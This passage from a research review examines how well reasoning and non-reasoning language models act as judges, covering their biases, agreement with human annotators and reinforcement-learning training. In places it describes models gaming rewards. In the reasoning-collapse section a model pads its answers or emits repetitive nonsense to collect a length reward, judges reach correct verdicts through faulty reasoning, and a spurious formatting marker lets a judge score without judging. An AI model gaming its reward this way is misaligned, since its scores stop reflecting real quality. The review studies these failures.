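The same habits that help a judge notice a missed instruction may also make it more easily swayed by superficial qualities. Huang and colleagues compared four reasoning models with their non-reasoning counterparts. Every reasoning model scored higher than its counterpart on LLMBar, by 3 to 24 points, but lower on BiasBench, by 4 to 16 points. BiasBench pairs a good response with a worse one that has some superficial attraction, such as greater length or more concrete detail.

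The published percentages imply that BiasBench has only 80 pairs, so the two Qwen3 losses, of three and four pairs, could be chance. The losses of R1 and QwQ, of 13 and 12 pairs, are harder to attribute to chance. On the 17 pairs that test for a preference for longer responses, DeepSeek-V3 was right on 15 and R1 on 10.

Huang and colleagues say this happens because reasoning judges evaluate responses systematically against a set of measures. Suppose a user wants one line to write in a colleague's leaving card. A judge that works through warmth, detail, originality and completeness may prefer a three-paragraph response to a short one on every point, and overlook that the user wanted one line. A judge that simply reacted to the two responses might have picked the short one.

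*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* seems to contradict this. It used another model to pad the worse response in each pair, and the 4B judge's consistency rose from 73.9% without reasoning to 83.5% with it. But it ran that test only on the verifiable part of RewardBench, where a judge that has worked out the right answer can ignore the padding. When there is no right answer, the judge has to decide how much length should count.

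Reasoning judges are good at applying a standard they are given. Huang and colleagues first asked each judge which of two HelpSteer2 responses was better overall, then asked it to consider only the one quality on which the other response was better. DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model, correctly switched its verdict in 87.8% of cases, and its reasoning counterpart R1 did so in 95.2%. The other three reasoning models also switched more often than their non-reasoning counterparts.

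This suggests that a better prompt could remove the bias. Huang and colleagues gave each judge some guidance on what matters in that type of task and had it write an evaluation plan before comparing the responses. R1's score on BiasBench rose from 65.0% to 97.5%, and DeepSeek-V3's rose from 81.3% to 98.8%. With the plan, DeepSeek-V3 was also slightly ahead of R1 on LLMBar and RewardBench. But QwQ kept a clear lead over Qwen2.5-32B on those two benchmarks, so planning doesn't always make up for the lack of reasoning training.

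*JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) may help explain these results by separating what a judge perceives in two responses, such as which is clearer or more detailed, from how much weight it gives each quality. The study had 21 models compare 50,013 pairs of responses overall and on 87 qualities. When two judges chose different overall winners, they still agreed on 85.9% of the single-quality comparisons, a figure that excludes two models with severe position bias. For one pair of home-workout plans, 19 judges split 8 to 11 on which was better, but all 19 rated the same plan as more specific, and all 18 that gave a consistent answer about insight rated the other as more insightful.

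The judges identify the same qualities in the responses but weight them differently, for example when deciding whether insight or specificity matters more to someone planning a workout. More careful reading would not settle that disagreement. When Cao and colleagues kept each judge's assessments of those qualities fixed and learned new weights from reference labels, average agreement with those labels on unseen pairs rose from 66.5% to 72.0%. Fitting such weights requires examples of people's preferences, which training on math doesn't provide.

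Judges who chose different winners, however, agreed only 64.2% of the time on which response was more factually accurate and 66.0% on which had the correct final answer. Reasoning therefore has room to improve how well judges perceive correctness. Cao and colleagues don't test this directly, because they don't compare judges with and without reasoning, but such an improvement would explain why the 70B Llama improved on checkable pairs and stayed flat on human votes.

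### Pressure from outside the responses

A judge should also ignore cues unrelated to the quality of a response. Wang and colleagues tested this by inserting false statements into the prompt. The bandwagon test adds a statement that most people favor the wrong answer, and the authority test adds one that attributes the wrong answer to an expert or a respected source. They counted how often the verdict stayed the same.

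They ran both tests on the four preference sets and on factual questions about math, chemistry, history and psychology. These are the average shares of unchanged verdicts across the four sets of each kind:

| Unchanged verdicts (%) | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 3.3 70B | Distilled 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon, preference | 67 | 77 | 61 | 67 |
| Bandwagon, factual | 81 | 88 | 76 | 61 |
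| Authority, preference | 91 | 90 | 94 | 83 |
| Authority, factual | 55 | 80 | 55 | 39 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are about as easy to sway as ordinary ones on preference pairs, and more robust on factual questions. The second half of that conclusion holds for R1 but not for the distilled Llama, which is less robust than the original on factual questions in both tests. The first half is too pessimistic about bandwagon pressure, since both reasoning models resisted it better than their twins on preference pairs. (In the factual bandwagon results, the history and psychology figures are identical for both reasoning models, which looks like a copying error, so that row is less certain than the others.)

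R1's advantage on factual questions may have little to do with judging, because the "judge" picks the right answer from ten options, as in an exam. Before any manipulation in the bandwagon test, R1 answered 92% of the math questions correctly and DeepSeek-V3 answered 56%. A model that can solve a problem has a good reason to disregard what most people are said to believe. R1 has no such solution to rely on when it judges a preference pair, and its accuracy on one of the sets fell from 73% to 37% when the prompt claimed that most people preferred the worse response.

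Wang and colleagues also report that reasoning models favor whichever response comes last. They attribute this to training data in which conclusions follow long reasoning. When they inserted a phrase like "wait, let me think about it" between the two responses, the DeepSeek models favored the later one more strongly.

DeepSeek-V3, the matched comparison for R1, has the same bias toward the last response, but more strongly. Averaged over the preference sets, V3 was right 89% of the time when the better response came last and 55% when it came first, compared with 81% and 70% for R1. Reasoning training may have reduced the bias, or the reduction may be due to some other difference between the two models.

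Switching on reasoning also made the 4B Qwen3 model's verdicts more consistent, but mainly where answers are checkable. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* swapped the order of the responses and measured how often the verdict stayed the same. With reasoning on, that share rose from 76.4% to 96.4% in the Reasoning category and from 72.8% to 80.0% in Chat Hard, and stayed at 95.3% in ordinary chat.

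### Models released in 2026

These matched comparisons all use models from 2024 and 2025. The three 2026 studies below test newer judges, but none compares a reasoning model with a matched non-reasoning model using human votes on open-ended responses.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten reasoning models as judges, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Kimi K3. In one task, which used human opinion as the standard, the judges rated how toxic or positive a sentence was on a scale from 1 to 7. Their average ratings differed from a human panel's by only 0.11 points. However, rating a single sentence is much easier than comparing two pieces of advice. The result also doesn't show whether reasoning helped, because all ten judges reason.

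Vaugrante and Hagendorff varied the amount of reasoning only in their other task, where the judge marks answers to very hard exam questions. Low and medium effort gave the same accuracy. The judge is given the correct answer, so it mostly has to check for a match, and extra reasoning can't help much.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) used GPT-5.6 models to judge agents that operate a computer. More reasoning generally improved the judges' scores, although judges with no reasoning sometimes beat those with a little. But when judging whether a subgoal was feasible, two of the models, Sol and Terra, generally did worse with more reasoning because they came to overestimate what is possible. *OSWorld-Pro* suggests that such questions are more subjective, since it may be unclear whether a task is impossible or nobody has found a way to do it yet. Feasibility is hard to check for this reason, but it is still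 a matter of fact rather than preference.

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) comes closer to open-ended judging, because its test sets include HelpSteer2. It compared three language-model judges with a cheaper decision model, then ran the judges again with more reasoning. On all 84 items where the decision model confidently disagreed with the label, the judges' median verdict matched the decision model's answer at both medium and high reasoning effort. Either the judges share a weakness that more reasoning doesn't fix, or some of the 84 labels are wrong.

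## Judging where human opinion is the only standard

Many public test sets mix opinion with matters of fact. Dong and colleagues, from Netflix and Duke University, came closer to testing opinion alone. They took four judging tasks from a recommendation service, where human annotators supply the labels, and measured whether reasoning helped models agree with the annotators. They conclude that reasoning learned on math and code often makes a model a worse judge of such material, but their results support the weaker claim that asking for reasoning has small and unpredictable effects. Research on annotators who disagree with one another suggests a more specific problem, which is that reasoning models tend to predict agreement among people.

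### Four yes-or-no tasks

In each task the judge answers "yes" or "no" about a single item, following Netflix's internal guidelines:

- Query sensitivity: does a user's query violate the guidelines on sensitive content?
- Response sensitivity: does a generated response comply with those guidelines?
- Text response quality: does the text of a response adequately address the query?
- ID response quality: does the catalog title in a response address the query?

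The annotators interpret a written policy rather than simply stating their preferences. Some items can probably also be partly checked. If a user asks for a short comedy and the response recommends a three-hour war film, the verdict depends little on taste.

Dong and colleagues compared three prompts. One asked for the verdict alone, one for an explanation before the verdict, and one for "explicit" reasoning, with the reasoning and the verdict in separate marked fields.

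They scored the judges by macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the judge is right when it gives that answer) and recall (how often the judge gives that answer when it is right). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", so a rare answer counts as much as a common one. If 10 of 100 queries are sensitive, a judge that always answers "no" is right 90% of the time but has a macro-F1 of only 0.47. A judge that guesses at random, but answers "yes" as often as the annotators do, scores about 0.5 on any task.

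The table gives averages over five runs. The two proprietary models are unnamed. For the general model and the two open ones, each cell shows the score for a verdict alone, then the score with reasoning. For the proprietary reasoning model, each cell shows the score at low effort, then at high effort.

| Macro-F1 | General model | Reasoning model | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.901 → 0.887 | 0.895 → 0.874 | 0.707 → 0.724 | 0.748 → 0.805 |
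| Response sensitivity | 0.622 → 0.619 | 0.564 → 0.580 | 0.555 → 0.646 | 0.561 → 0.520 |
| Text response quality | 0.892 → 0.876 | 0.882 → 0.863 | 0.402 → 0.465 | 0.458 → 0.512 |
| ID response quality | 0.513 → 0.520 | 0.503 → 0.502 | 0.505 → 0.518 | 0.544 → 0.539 |

Explicit reasoning lowered the general model's score on three tasks, but by no more than 0.016. Dong and colleagues report that scores varied by less than 0.01 between runs. This is weak evidence that the drops are real, because the model always picked the most probable next token, so repeated runs should nearly match. The choice of test items is a larger source of uncertainty, and the paper doesn't give the sizes of the test sets. If a set had 500 items and the two prompts led to different verdicts on 5% of them, a gap of up to about 0.02 could be chance.

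The gap was wider when the general model judged each response-sensitivity item eight times and the verdict was decided by majority vote. Its score rose from 0.622 to 0.690 when it gave only verdicts, but fell from 0.619 to 0.574 when it reasoned explicitly. Dong and colleagues suggest that voting reinforces unhelpful reasoning. That explanation doesn't extend to the reasoning model, whose score rose by 0.04 to 0.05 with voting.

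Among the open models, Mistral improved with reasoning on all four tasks, while Qwen improved on two and got worse on two. But both models scored near or below chance on the two quality tasks, and Mistral remained below chance on text quality even after its improvement. Query sensitivity is the only task on which either model did fairly well, and Qwen gained more from reasoning there than Mistral did.

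### Reasoning collapse

Dong and colleagues then trained both open models with GRPO, rewarding each verdict that matched the annotators' label. They also tried Dr. GRPO, a variant that removes the adjustments for response length and the spread of rewards, and GSPO, a variant that works on whole responses instead of single tokens. Dr. GRPO's scores all fall between those of GRPO and GSPO.

| Macro-F1 with reasoning | Mistral: before, GRPO, GSPO | Qwen: before, GRPO, GSPO |
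|---|---|---|
| Query sensitivity | 0.724, 0.765, 0.802 | 0.805, 0.749, 0.762 |
| Response sensitivity | 0.646, 0.672, 0.705 | 0.520, 0.493, 0.504 |
| Text response quality | 0.465, 0.490, 0.520 | 0.512, 0.558, 0.565 |
| ID response quality | 0.518, 0.535, 0.550 | 0.539, 0.519, 0.526 |

Mistral improved on every task, while Qwen improved on text quality but got worse on three others. After about 70 training steps, responses also became much shorter, which Dong and colleagues call reasoning collapse. According to them, guessing the label directly earns at least as much reward as deliberating, so the model learns to stop deliberating.

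"Collapse" may be too strong. In the reported version of Qwen, responses to query-sensitivity items had shrunk from about 300 tokens to about 170, which still leaves room for a paragraph of explanation. The drop in score is also a little odd, because the reported checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) is the one that did best on validation data, and a checkpoint from early in training should have scored close to the original 0.805. Perhaps none was saved that early.

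To prevent the shortening, they tried paying the model for length. When every extra token earned a reward, Qwen produced repetitive nonsense up to the limit of 8,192 tokens, and its score on query sensitivity fell to 0.210. When they instead penalized responses shorter than 1,000 tokens, Qwen padded its responses to about 990 tokens and scored 0.760. The version that worked pays for length only when the verdict is right. For a response of L tokens, the reward is:

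- 1 + 0.0002 × L if the verdict is right and L is below 1,000
- 1 if the verdict is right and L is 1,000 or more
- 0 if the verdict is wrong

The reward is 1.034 for a correct verdict after 170 tokens and 1.196 for one after 980 tokens. With this reward, Qwen's responses settled at about 980 tokens and its score rose to 0.851, compared with 0.805 before training. On ID response quality, it scored 0.572, up from 0.539 before training.

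The result shows that reinforcement learning can improve Qwen at this task, but not that the longer reasoning caused the improvement. The published results include no version of Qwen trained to give only its verdict, and such a model might have done just as well. Length alone wasn't enough, since the padded responses were equally long and scored 0.09 lower. It is also unclear why the two rewards led to such different results, because once nearly every response is about 980 tokens long, both rewards depend mostly on whether the verdict is right.

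Reasoning can shrink during training on objective tasks as well as subjective ones. *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning* (2025) trained models to read several candidate solutions to problems with known answers, then settle on an answer. Their reasoning quickly shortened, and versions trained without any reasoning did only slightly worse. *LongWriter-Zero* (2025), by contrast, found that the length of models' thinking leveled off when reinforcement learning taught them to write very long texts. *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) found that, on math, GRPO favors responses resembling those a model writes in its thinking mode.

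These results suggest that reasoning gets longer or shorter depending on whether it helps earn the reward, though details of the training also matter. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), GRPO shortened models' thinking about moral dilemmas while lengthening their answers. Both the thinking and the answers grew longer when the researchers removed a setting that excludes part of the text from training updates.

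### Whether math is to blame

Dong and colleagues attribute the contrast between Qwen and Mistral to Qwen's extensive training on math. They argue that this training left Qwen with a rigid, proof-like way of reasoning that doesn't suit human-centered guidelines, while Mistral could reason more flexibly.

The two models come from different companies and differ in training data, instruction tuning and much else, any of which could explain the contrast. Mistral also had more room to improve. Its best query sensitivity score after training, 0.802, is slightly below Qwen's starting score of 0.805. Proof-like reasoning also helped Qwen on two of the four tasks before training, which it should not have done if it were the problem. A better test would be to give one model extra math training and compare it with the original.

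*Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026) comes closer to that test by comparing reasoning models with ordinary models from the same base. The models labeled movie reviews as positive or negative, placed Amazon reviews on a five-point scale, and matched short posts to one of 27 emotions. The results seem at first to support Dong and colleagues. R1 scored 78.0 on movie reviews, compared with 97.9 for DeepSeek-V3, and the distilled 70B Llama scored 64.1 on Amazon reviews, compared with 82.5 for the original.

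Those scores come from prompts with no worked examples. With the number of examples that helped each model most, R1 tied with V3 on movie reviews at 99.3 and beat it on Amazon reviews by 4.8 points. R1 could evidently tell a positive review from a negative one, and the examples may have helped it give the kind of answer the test required. The distilled Llama still trailed the original Llama by 12.7 points on Amazon reviews, but led it by 4.8 points on emotions.

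Huang and Wang also tested Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Without examples, thinking improved emotion labeling at all four sizes, by 1.1 to 6.9 points. It changed the scores on movie reviews by less than two points and had mixed effects on Amazon reviews. Their explanation is that telling disappointment from sadness requires weighing subtle cues, whereas thinking at length about a clearly positive review leads a model to dwell on minor complaints.

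*PerSo* (2026), which tests social intelligence in persuasion, found similarly mixed results in newer models. Thinking raised the largest Qwen3.5 model's accuracy at identifying emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%, but all three model sizes became slightly worse at identifying intent. Labeling an emotion is simpler than judging advice, but the results don't fit a general rule that reasoning developed on math makes models worse at reading people.

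### Judging in character

If the style of reasoning matters, changing it should change the verdicts. Dong and colleagues had the general proprietary model impersonate 1,500 characters from a public role-play dataset. In each role, the model wrote a short chain of reasoning and a verdict for every item in a subset of one sensitivity task. On that subset, macro-F1 ranged from 0.416 for the worst persona to 0.792 for the best. On ID response quality, it ranged from about 0.33 to 0.65, with most personas near 0.45.

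They infer that much of what looks like error is a mismatch between reasoning style and task. They propose training a model on many personas' reasoning, then using reinforcement learning to teach it which persona suits each query. They have not yet built this system.

With 1,500 personas, the range from worst to best exaggerates the differences between them. If every persona had a true accuracy of 60% and made mistakes independently, chance alone would spread their measured accuracies over about 33 points on 100 items, or about 10 points on 1,000 items. Chance would produce a narrower spread in practice, because personas played by the same model make many of the same mistakes. The paper doesn't give the number of items, so it is hard to know how much of the range is real.

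It also doesn't specify whether the sensitivity task was query sensitivity or response sensitivity. If it was query sensitivity, even the best persona scored far below the 0.901 the model scored without a persona. If it was response sensitivity, the best persona scored far above the model's 0.622 without one, but Dong and colleagues could identify that persona only by consulting the annotators' labels. On ID response quality, the model did worse with the typical persona than with none.

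A persona also changes a model's opinions, not just its style of reasoning. A model playing a strict censor will flag more queries than one playing a shock comedian, whether or not it gives reasons. Asking each persona for only a verdict would help separate the effect of its opinions from that of its reasoning.

### When annotators disagree

When people disagree, a good judge might recognize the disagreement instead of picking a side. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) had models predict the share of annotators who would give a text a particular label. The texts were social media posts, labeled for hate speech or emotion, and chatbot responses from HelpSteer2. If 60% of annotators call a post hateful and the model predicts 90%, its error is 0.3.

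The study compared DeepSeek-R1 and four distilled models with ordinary counterparts, which answered both with and without a chain of thought. It used a random sample of items and a second set containing only items on which at least a third of annotators disagreed with the majority.

The reasoning models did better than their counterparts in 18% of 50 comparisons on the closely split items, but in 62% on the random sample, where people agreed more often. Both differences are statistically significant.

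The two results are consistent if reasoning models tend toward definite answers. Ni and colleagues examined 40 posts on which R1 and DeepSeek-V3 made very different predictions, and V3 predicted more disagreement in 87.5% of them. R1's reasoning tended to assume that all annotators would apply the guidelines the same way. For example, R1 reasoned that "the left" is not a protected group, while V3 considered that people on the left might take offense.

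Even the ordinary models underestimated how divided people were. On the closely split items, always predicting 50% would give an error of at most 0.17, and no type of model had an average error that low on any dataset.

Ni and colleagues suggest that RLVR, by rewarding a single correct answer, makes models worse at understanding questions with several defensible ones. Their detailed results raise the possibility that imitation did most of the damage, as it did in Huan and colleagues' experiment with math training. On the closely split items, R1, which learned through reinforcement learning, did better than both versions of V3 in 5 of 10 comparisons (twice by only 0.001). The distilled models, which learned by imitation, did better than both versions of their counterparts in only 4 of 40. But R1 is also much larger than the distilled models, which could explain the difference instead.

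Asking the ordinary models for a chain of thought improved their predictions in 70% of comparisons on the closely split items, so reasoning itself doesn't seem to be the problem.

A judge usually has to give one verdict, however, and the reasoning models were better at that. When Ni and colleagues asked for the most likely label and sampled each model ten times, the reasoning models matched the majority more closely in 62.5% of comparisons. On HelpSteer2, without examples in the prompt, the distilled 32B and 70B models had F1 scores of 0.76 and 0.75, while their counterparts scored 0.70 and 0.69 with a chain of thought. This is some of the better evidence that reasoning models match human opinion of open-ended responses more closely. The evidence is still modest, because this F1 counts only the positive label, and a judge that gave every response that label might score close to 0.70.

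In the test by Whitehouse and colleagues, the distilled 70B model improved very little on human votes. The labels may explain some of the difference, since the majority judgment of several annotators is more consistent than one user's vote.

Methods for checking mathematical reasoning also transfer poorly to predicting disagreement among annotators. The shared task described in *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (2025) invited teams to predict either the spread of labels on an item or each annotator's own label. In *BoN Appetit Team at LeWiDi-2025*, Ruiz, Peng and colleagues (2025) had Qwen3-32B make ten predictions for each item. Averaging them reduced the error in predicted spreads on all four datasets. For sarcasm ratings, the average distance from the actual spread fell from 1.00 to 0.91.

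They also tried a technique from math, in which another model grades every step of the reasoning for correctness and the prediction with the best grades is used. The error on sarcasm was then 1.01, no better than with a single prediction. Always choosing the best of the ten predictions would have cut the error to 0.51, so the ten included good predictions that grading the steps didn't identify.

### The kind of reasoning and the amount

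More reasoning rarely helped in these experiments. Raising the proprietary reasoning model's effort from low to high lowered its score on three of the four Netflix tasks. Ni and colleagues made the distilled models think longer by replacing the marker that ends their thinking with the word "Wait", but this seldom improved their predictions significantly. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026) tested five frontier models with and without thinking. The models' agreement with one another was 0.78 in one mode and 0.79 in the other, where 1 is perfect agreement. These figures don't measure the models' agreement with people.

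Changing what the reasoning contains had larger effects. Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Through the Judge's Eyes*, started from ratings that people had given to stories, essays, summaries, translations and chatbot responses. The raters had left no record of their reasons, so Zhang and colleagues had a reasoning model supply some:

1. DeepSeek-R1 reads an item and the raters' instructions, and writes 16 chains of thought, each ending in a rating.
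2. A program discards every chain whose rating differs from the human one and keeps the first that matches.
3. An 8-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 learns to reproduce the chain of thought followed by the rating.

Zhang and colleagues measured agreement with people using Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. Training on ratings with inferred reasoning raised the average tau across eight kinds of rating from 0.197 to 0.281, while training on the ratings alone lowered it slightly, to 0.191. For the helpfulness of chatbot responses, tau rose from 0.176 to 0.264 with the inferred reasoning and fell to 0.072 without it.

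The comparison isn't entirely clean. Each model trained with the reasoning included learned one kind of rating, while the ratings-only model learned all the tasks together. The ratings-only model also had to stop thinking before it answered, even though reasoning models have learned to think first.

The experiment nevertheless counts against the idea that reasoning developed on math is unsuited to human judgments, because the useful chains came from R1. Chains from GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, helped less and raised the average only to 0.237. R1 seems to have needed the human ratings to identify which of its chains reach the same ratings people do. A matching rating doesn't prove that the model and the person reasoned the same way. A person may have given a story a 2 because it was dull, while the model gave it a 2 because the plot had a hole.

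Zhang and colleagues also used the chains to write clearer rating instructions, which they gave to four stronger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The models' average tau rose from 0.316 to 0.361 without further training, so part of the benefit comes from stating the standard explicitly.

The results were weakest for how engaging a story is, probably the most personal of the eight ratings. Clearer instructions raised the stronger models' tau on engagement from 0.303 to 0.380, but training on R1's chains lowered the small model's from 0.275 to 0.048. The same training raised the small model's tau on the stories' complexity from 0.177 to 0.463. Zhang and colleagues suspect they had too few good examples of engagement ratings. They had also removed the stories on which raters disagreed most, so neither engagement result covers those stories.

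## How reinforcement learning on preference data trains a judge

A developer can also train a judge directly on preference data, which is the subject of claim (c). J1, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM, which appeared in April and May 2025, all learn from rewards for matching a label. They differ in where the labels come from and what else the reward depends on.

### Turning a preference into a checkable problem

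No program can mark a letter of complaint right or wrong, but a program can easily mark a judge's verdict on two letters. The judge reads the prompt and both responses, writes out its reasoning, and ends with A or B. The program compares that letter with the label. *S2J* (2025), a paper on the gap between solving problems and judging solutions, defines the reward this way:

- 1 if the verdict equals the label
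- 0 otherwise

Suppose a tenant wants to email her landlord about a broken boiler. Response A is short and firm, and response B is long and apologetic. The person who labeled the pair preferred A, so a judge that picks A gets a reward of 1, whatever reasons it gives. The program checks only whether the judge agrees with the label, not whether A is the better email.

If an irrelevant feature of the responses predicts the label, a judge can earn the reward by learning to detect that feature. Chen and colleagues found an extreme case while preparing the data for RM-R1. In one part of Skywork Reward Preference 80K, a popular set of preference pairs, the rejected responses consistently contained a formatting marker that opens a turn in a chat, and the accepted responses did not. A judge could have scored perfectly on those pairs by looking for the marker. Chen and colleagues removed that part,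 which made up about 30% of the dataset.

### How five verdicts become an update

All three systems use GRPO, which here compares several judgments of the same pair. J1 makes five judgments per pair and RM-R1 makes seven. The advantage of judgment i is:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here r_i is the reward for judgment i, and the mean and standard deviation cover all the judgments of that pair. Suppose the label is A and the five verdicts are A, A, B, A and B. The rewards are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 0, with a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of √0.24, or about 0.49. Each judgment that ended in A has an advantage of 0.4 / 0.49 = +0.82, and each that ended in B has −0.6 / 0.49 = −1.22.

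Every token in a judgment gets the same advantage, so the update makes the reasoning that led to A more probable along with the verdict itself. The sizes depend on how many of the five verdicts match the label:

| Verdicts that match | Advantage of a match | Advantage of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | none to reward | 0 |
| 1 of 5 | +2.00 | −0.50 |
| 2 of 5 | +1.22 | −0.82 |
| 3 of 5 | +0.82 | −1.22 |
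| 4 of 5 | +0.50 | −2.00 |
| 5 of 5 | 0 | none to penalize |

As with answers to a math problem, the model learns nothing from a pair when all five verdicts agree. The formula would then divide zero by zero, which JudgeLRM's version avoids by adding a small constant to the denominator. Easy pairs soon stop contributing. If a judge matches the label on a given pair 90% of the time, all five verdicts will match it 59% of the time.

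A model that can't solve a math problem usually gets every attempt wrong, so it learns nothing from that problem. But a judge that can't tell which response is better will still match the preference label about half the time. If it guesses randomly five times per pair, it will get a mix of right and wrong answers on 94% of pairs, and the update will favor whatever reasoning happened to come before the right ones. The effects of these random updates should mostly cancel out over thousands of pairs, but they make training noisier.

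A wrong label does more damage because it reverses the update. If the label in the example had been B, the three A judgments would have had an advantage of −0.82 and the two B judgments +1.22. If labels are right with probability q and the errors are random, the average update is 2q − 1 times what it would be with perfect labels. At q = 0.75, it is half as large but still in the right direction. Errors that follow a pattern don't cancel like this. If the people labeling the pairs tend to pick the longer response, the judge learns to do the same.

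Math training can still work with far more errors than that. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced a share of the correct answers in math and science training data with the model's own most common wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains with up to 70% of the answers wrong. When a judge chooses between two verdicts, the average update would point the wrong way once more than half of the labels were wrong. Llama models were less robust than Qwen on math, and fitted the wrong answers nearly as fast as the right ones. J1 starts from Llama models, so the quality of its labels may matter a lot, although the experiment didn't involve judging.

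### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

A correct answer to a math problem is usually a sign of sound reasoning, because few wrong methods produce the right number. A correct choice between two responses is much weaker evidence, because a judge with only two options can easily guess right. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers often drop true-or-false and multiple-choice questions from math training data because they are also easy to guess, or rewrite them so that the model has to supply the answer.

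Researchers used HelpSteer3, a preference dataset in which people explain their choices, to measure how often judges reach correct verdicts through faulty reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared each judge's criticisms of the responses with the ones people had written. The criticisms failed this comparison for 44% of correct verdicts from a 7-billion-parameter version of RM-R1, 34% of those from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and 26% of those from Gemini itself. On math problems, by contrast, the models very rarely reached a right answer through invalid reasoning.

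The 44% is probably somewhat too high, since a judge may have a good reason that the person didn't think of or didn't write down. Gemini also made mistakes in the comparison. It was right on 80% to 94% of the 49 criticisms that the researchers had checked by hand, depending on how it measured the overlap. But even if the reasoning was sound in half of the apparent failures, a label-only reward would still often reinforce poor reasoning.

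*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of two models reaching the same verdict for different reasons. A user asked for ads for a product called Tips, with a 100-character limit and a message about playing in advance to relieve stress. OpenAI's o3 and the smaller o3-mini both preferred response B, as a human expert had. The expert made four points: A left out the product's name, used hashtags and exceeded the character limit, while B left out the idea of playing in advance. o3 found three of these points. o3-mini found none, and instead praised B for its emoji and for a heading that read "Under 100 Characters", without counting the characters.

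A reward based only on the label gives both judgments a 1. Wang and colleagues propose multiplying that reward by a score for how well the judge's reasons match the expert's, which would give o3-mini's judgment a zero. In their experiments, training on labels alone made the judge's reasons less like people's, while the combined reward raised the match from 25% to 37%. But someone has to write down the expert's reasons, and few preference datasets include them. J1, RM-R1 and JudgeLRM do not use human-written reasons.

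A judge can also check most of the expert's points about the ads, so it needs no particular taste in advertising to judge this pair correctly.

### J1's altered requests

Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta trained J1 on pairs of responses without human preference labels. About 5,000 pairs answer competition problems from the MATH dataset, and the worse response in each reached a wrong answer. In the 17,000 WildChat pairs, the worse response answers an altered version of the user's request.

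Suppose a user asked for a vegetarian dinner for six that she could cook the day before. The altered request might ask for a vegetarian dinner for two in under half an hour. A good answer to the altered request could be well written and appetizing, but it would be no use to her. A label that ranks it below the response to her original request is therefore usually right, and takes almost no effort to produce. The label could be wrong if the alteration was trivial or the response to the original request was poor.

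With pairs made this way, the judge rarely has to choose between two responses that both fit the request but differ in tact or good sense.

Whitehouse and colleagues took these pairs from EvalPlanner, an earlier judge trained with direct preference optimization, a method that learns from a fixed collection of good and bad judgments. J1 instead learns from judgments it writes during training. Because J1 and EvalPlanner use the same pairs, Whitehouse and colleagues can compare the two methods without a difference in data.

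To counter position bias, they include every pair twice, once in each order, and process both versions in the same batch. A judge that always picked the first response would be right exactly half the time. They tried two rewards:

- The correctness reward is 1 for each verdict that matches the label.
- The consistency reward is 1 only if the judge picks the better response in both orders.

The consistency reward also reduces the expected reward for guessing. But the main J1 models use the correctness reward, and only a variant of the 8B model uses the consistency reward. In that variant, it cut the share of verdicts that changed with the order of the responses from 36.8% to 28.7% on the checkable part of PPE, but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

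Whitehouse and colleagues report that J1 learns to set out criteria, write its own reference answer and recheck the responses for correctness. But the training prompt already includes instructions to give criteria, a detailed comparison and, "when helpful, a reference answer", so at least some of this behavior may come from the prompt. Training could still have improved the criteria and reference answers, or taught the model when a reference answer is worth writing.

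J1 also has a pointwise version, which scores each response separately from 0 to 10. There were no correct scores to train it on, so it learned from the same pairs. Both judgments receive a reward of 1 if the better response gets the higher score, so scores of 7.5 and 6 receive the same reward as scores of 3 and 2.9. This teaches the model to rank two responses to the same prompt, but it doesn't fix what a 7 means, so a 7 for a poem and a 7 for a tax question may not reflect similar quality.

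The order of two responses can't affect a judge that scores each response separately, but such a judge can give both the same score. The 8B version did so on 8% to 9% of the pairs in two test sets, and the 70B version on 14% to 17%.

### RM-R1's two stages

RM-R1 trains judges from ordinary Qwen2.5 Instruct models and from DeepSeek-distilled Qwen models, which already write long chains of thought. It uses versions of each with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The ordinary models first learn to imitate stronger judges and then go through reinforcement learning, while the distilled models go straight to reinforcement learning.

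The imitation stage uses about 8,700 pairs, or 12% of the data:

1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet judges each pair and explains its reasoning.
2. About a quarter of its verdicts don't match the label, mainly on harder chat prompts.
3. For those pairs, OpenAI's o3 receives Claude's reasoning and the label, and writes new reasoning that ends in the labeled verdict.
4. The Qwen model learns to reproduce the resulting judgments.

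On a math pair, showing o3 the label gives it the correct answer to explain. On a difficult chat pair, Claude may have disagreed with the label because the label was wrong or because the choice was a matter of taste, and o3 then has to argue for a verdict it might not have reached on its own. About 2,200 of the examples are of this kind. In their work on human ratings, Zhang and colleagues handled this problem more cautiously by keeping only chains of thought that had reached the human rating unaided.

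Imitation also passes on some of the teachers' priorities. Chen and colleagues started with Claude partly because its judgments took safety into account, whereas o3's tended to put helpfulness ahead of safety. If an imitating judge improves on safety questions, the gain may come from imitating Claude rather than from learning to reason.

In the reinforcement learning stage, a verdict earns +1 if it matches the label and −1 if it doesn't. This gives the same advantages as J1's rewards of 1 and 0, because GRPO subtracts the mean and divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any shift or rescaling of the two values. If three of five verdicts match, the mean is now 0.2 and the standard deviation 0.98, and the advantages are again +0.82 and −1.22.

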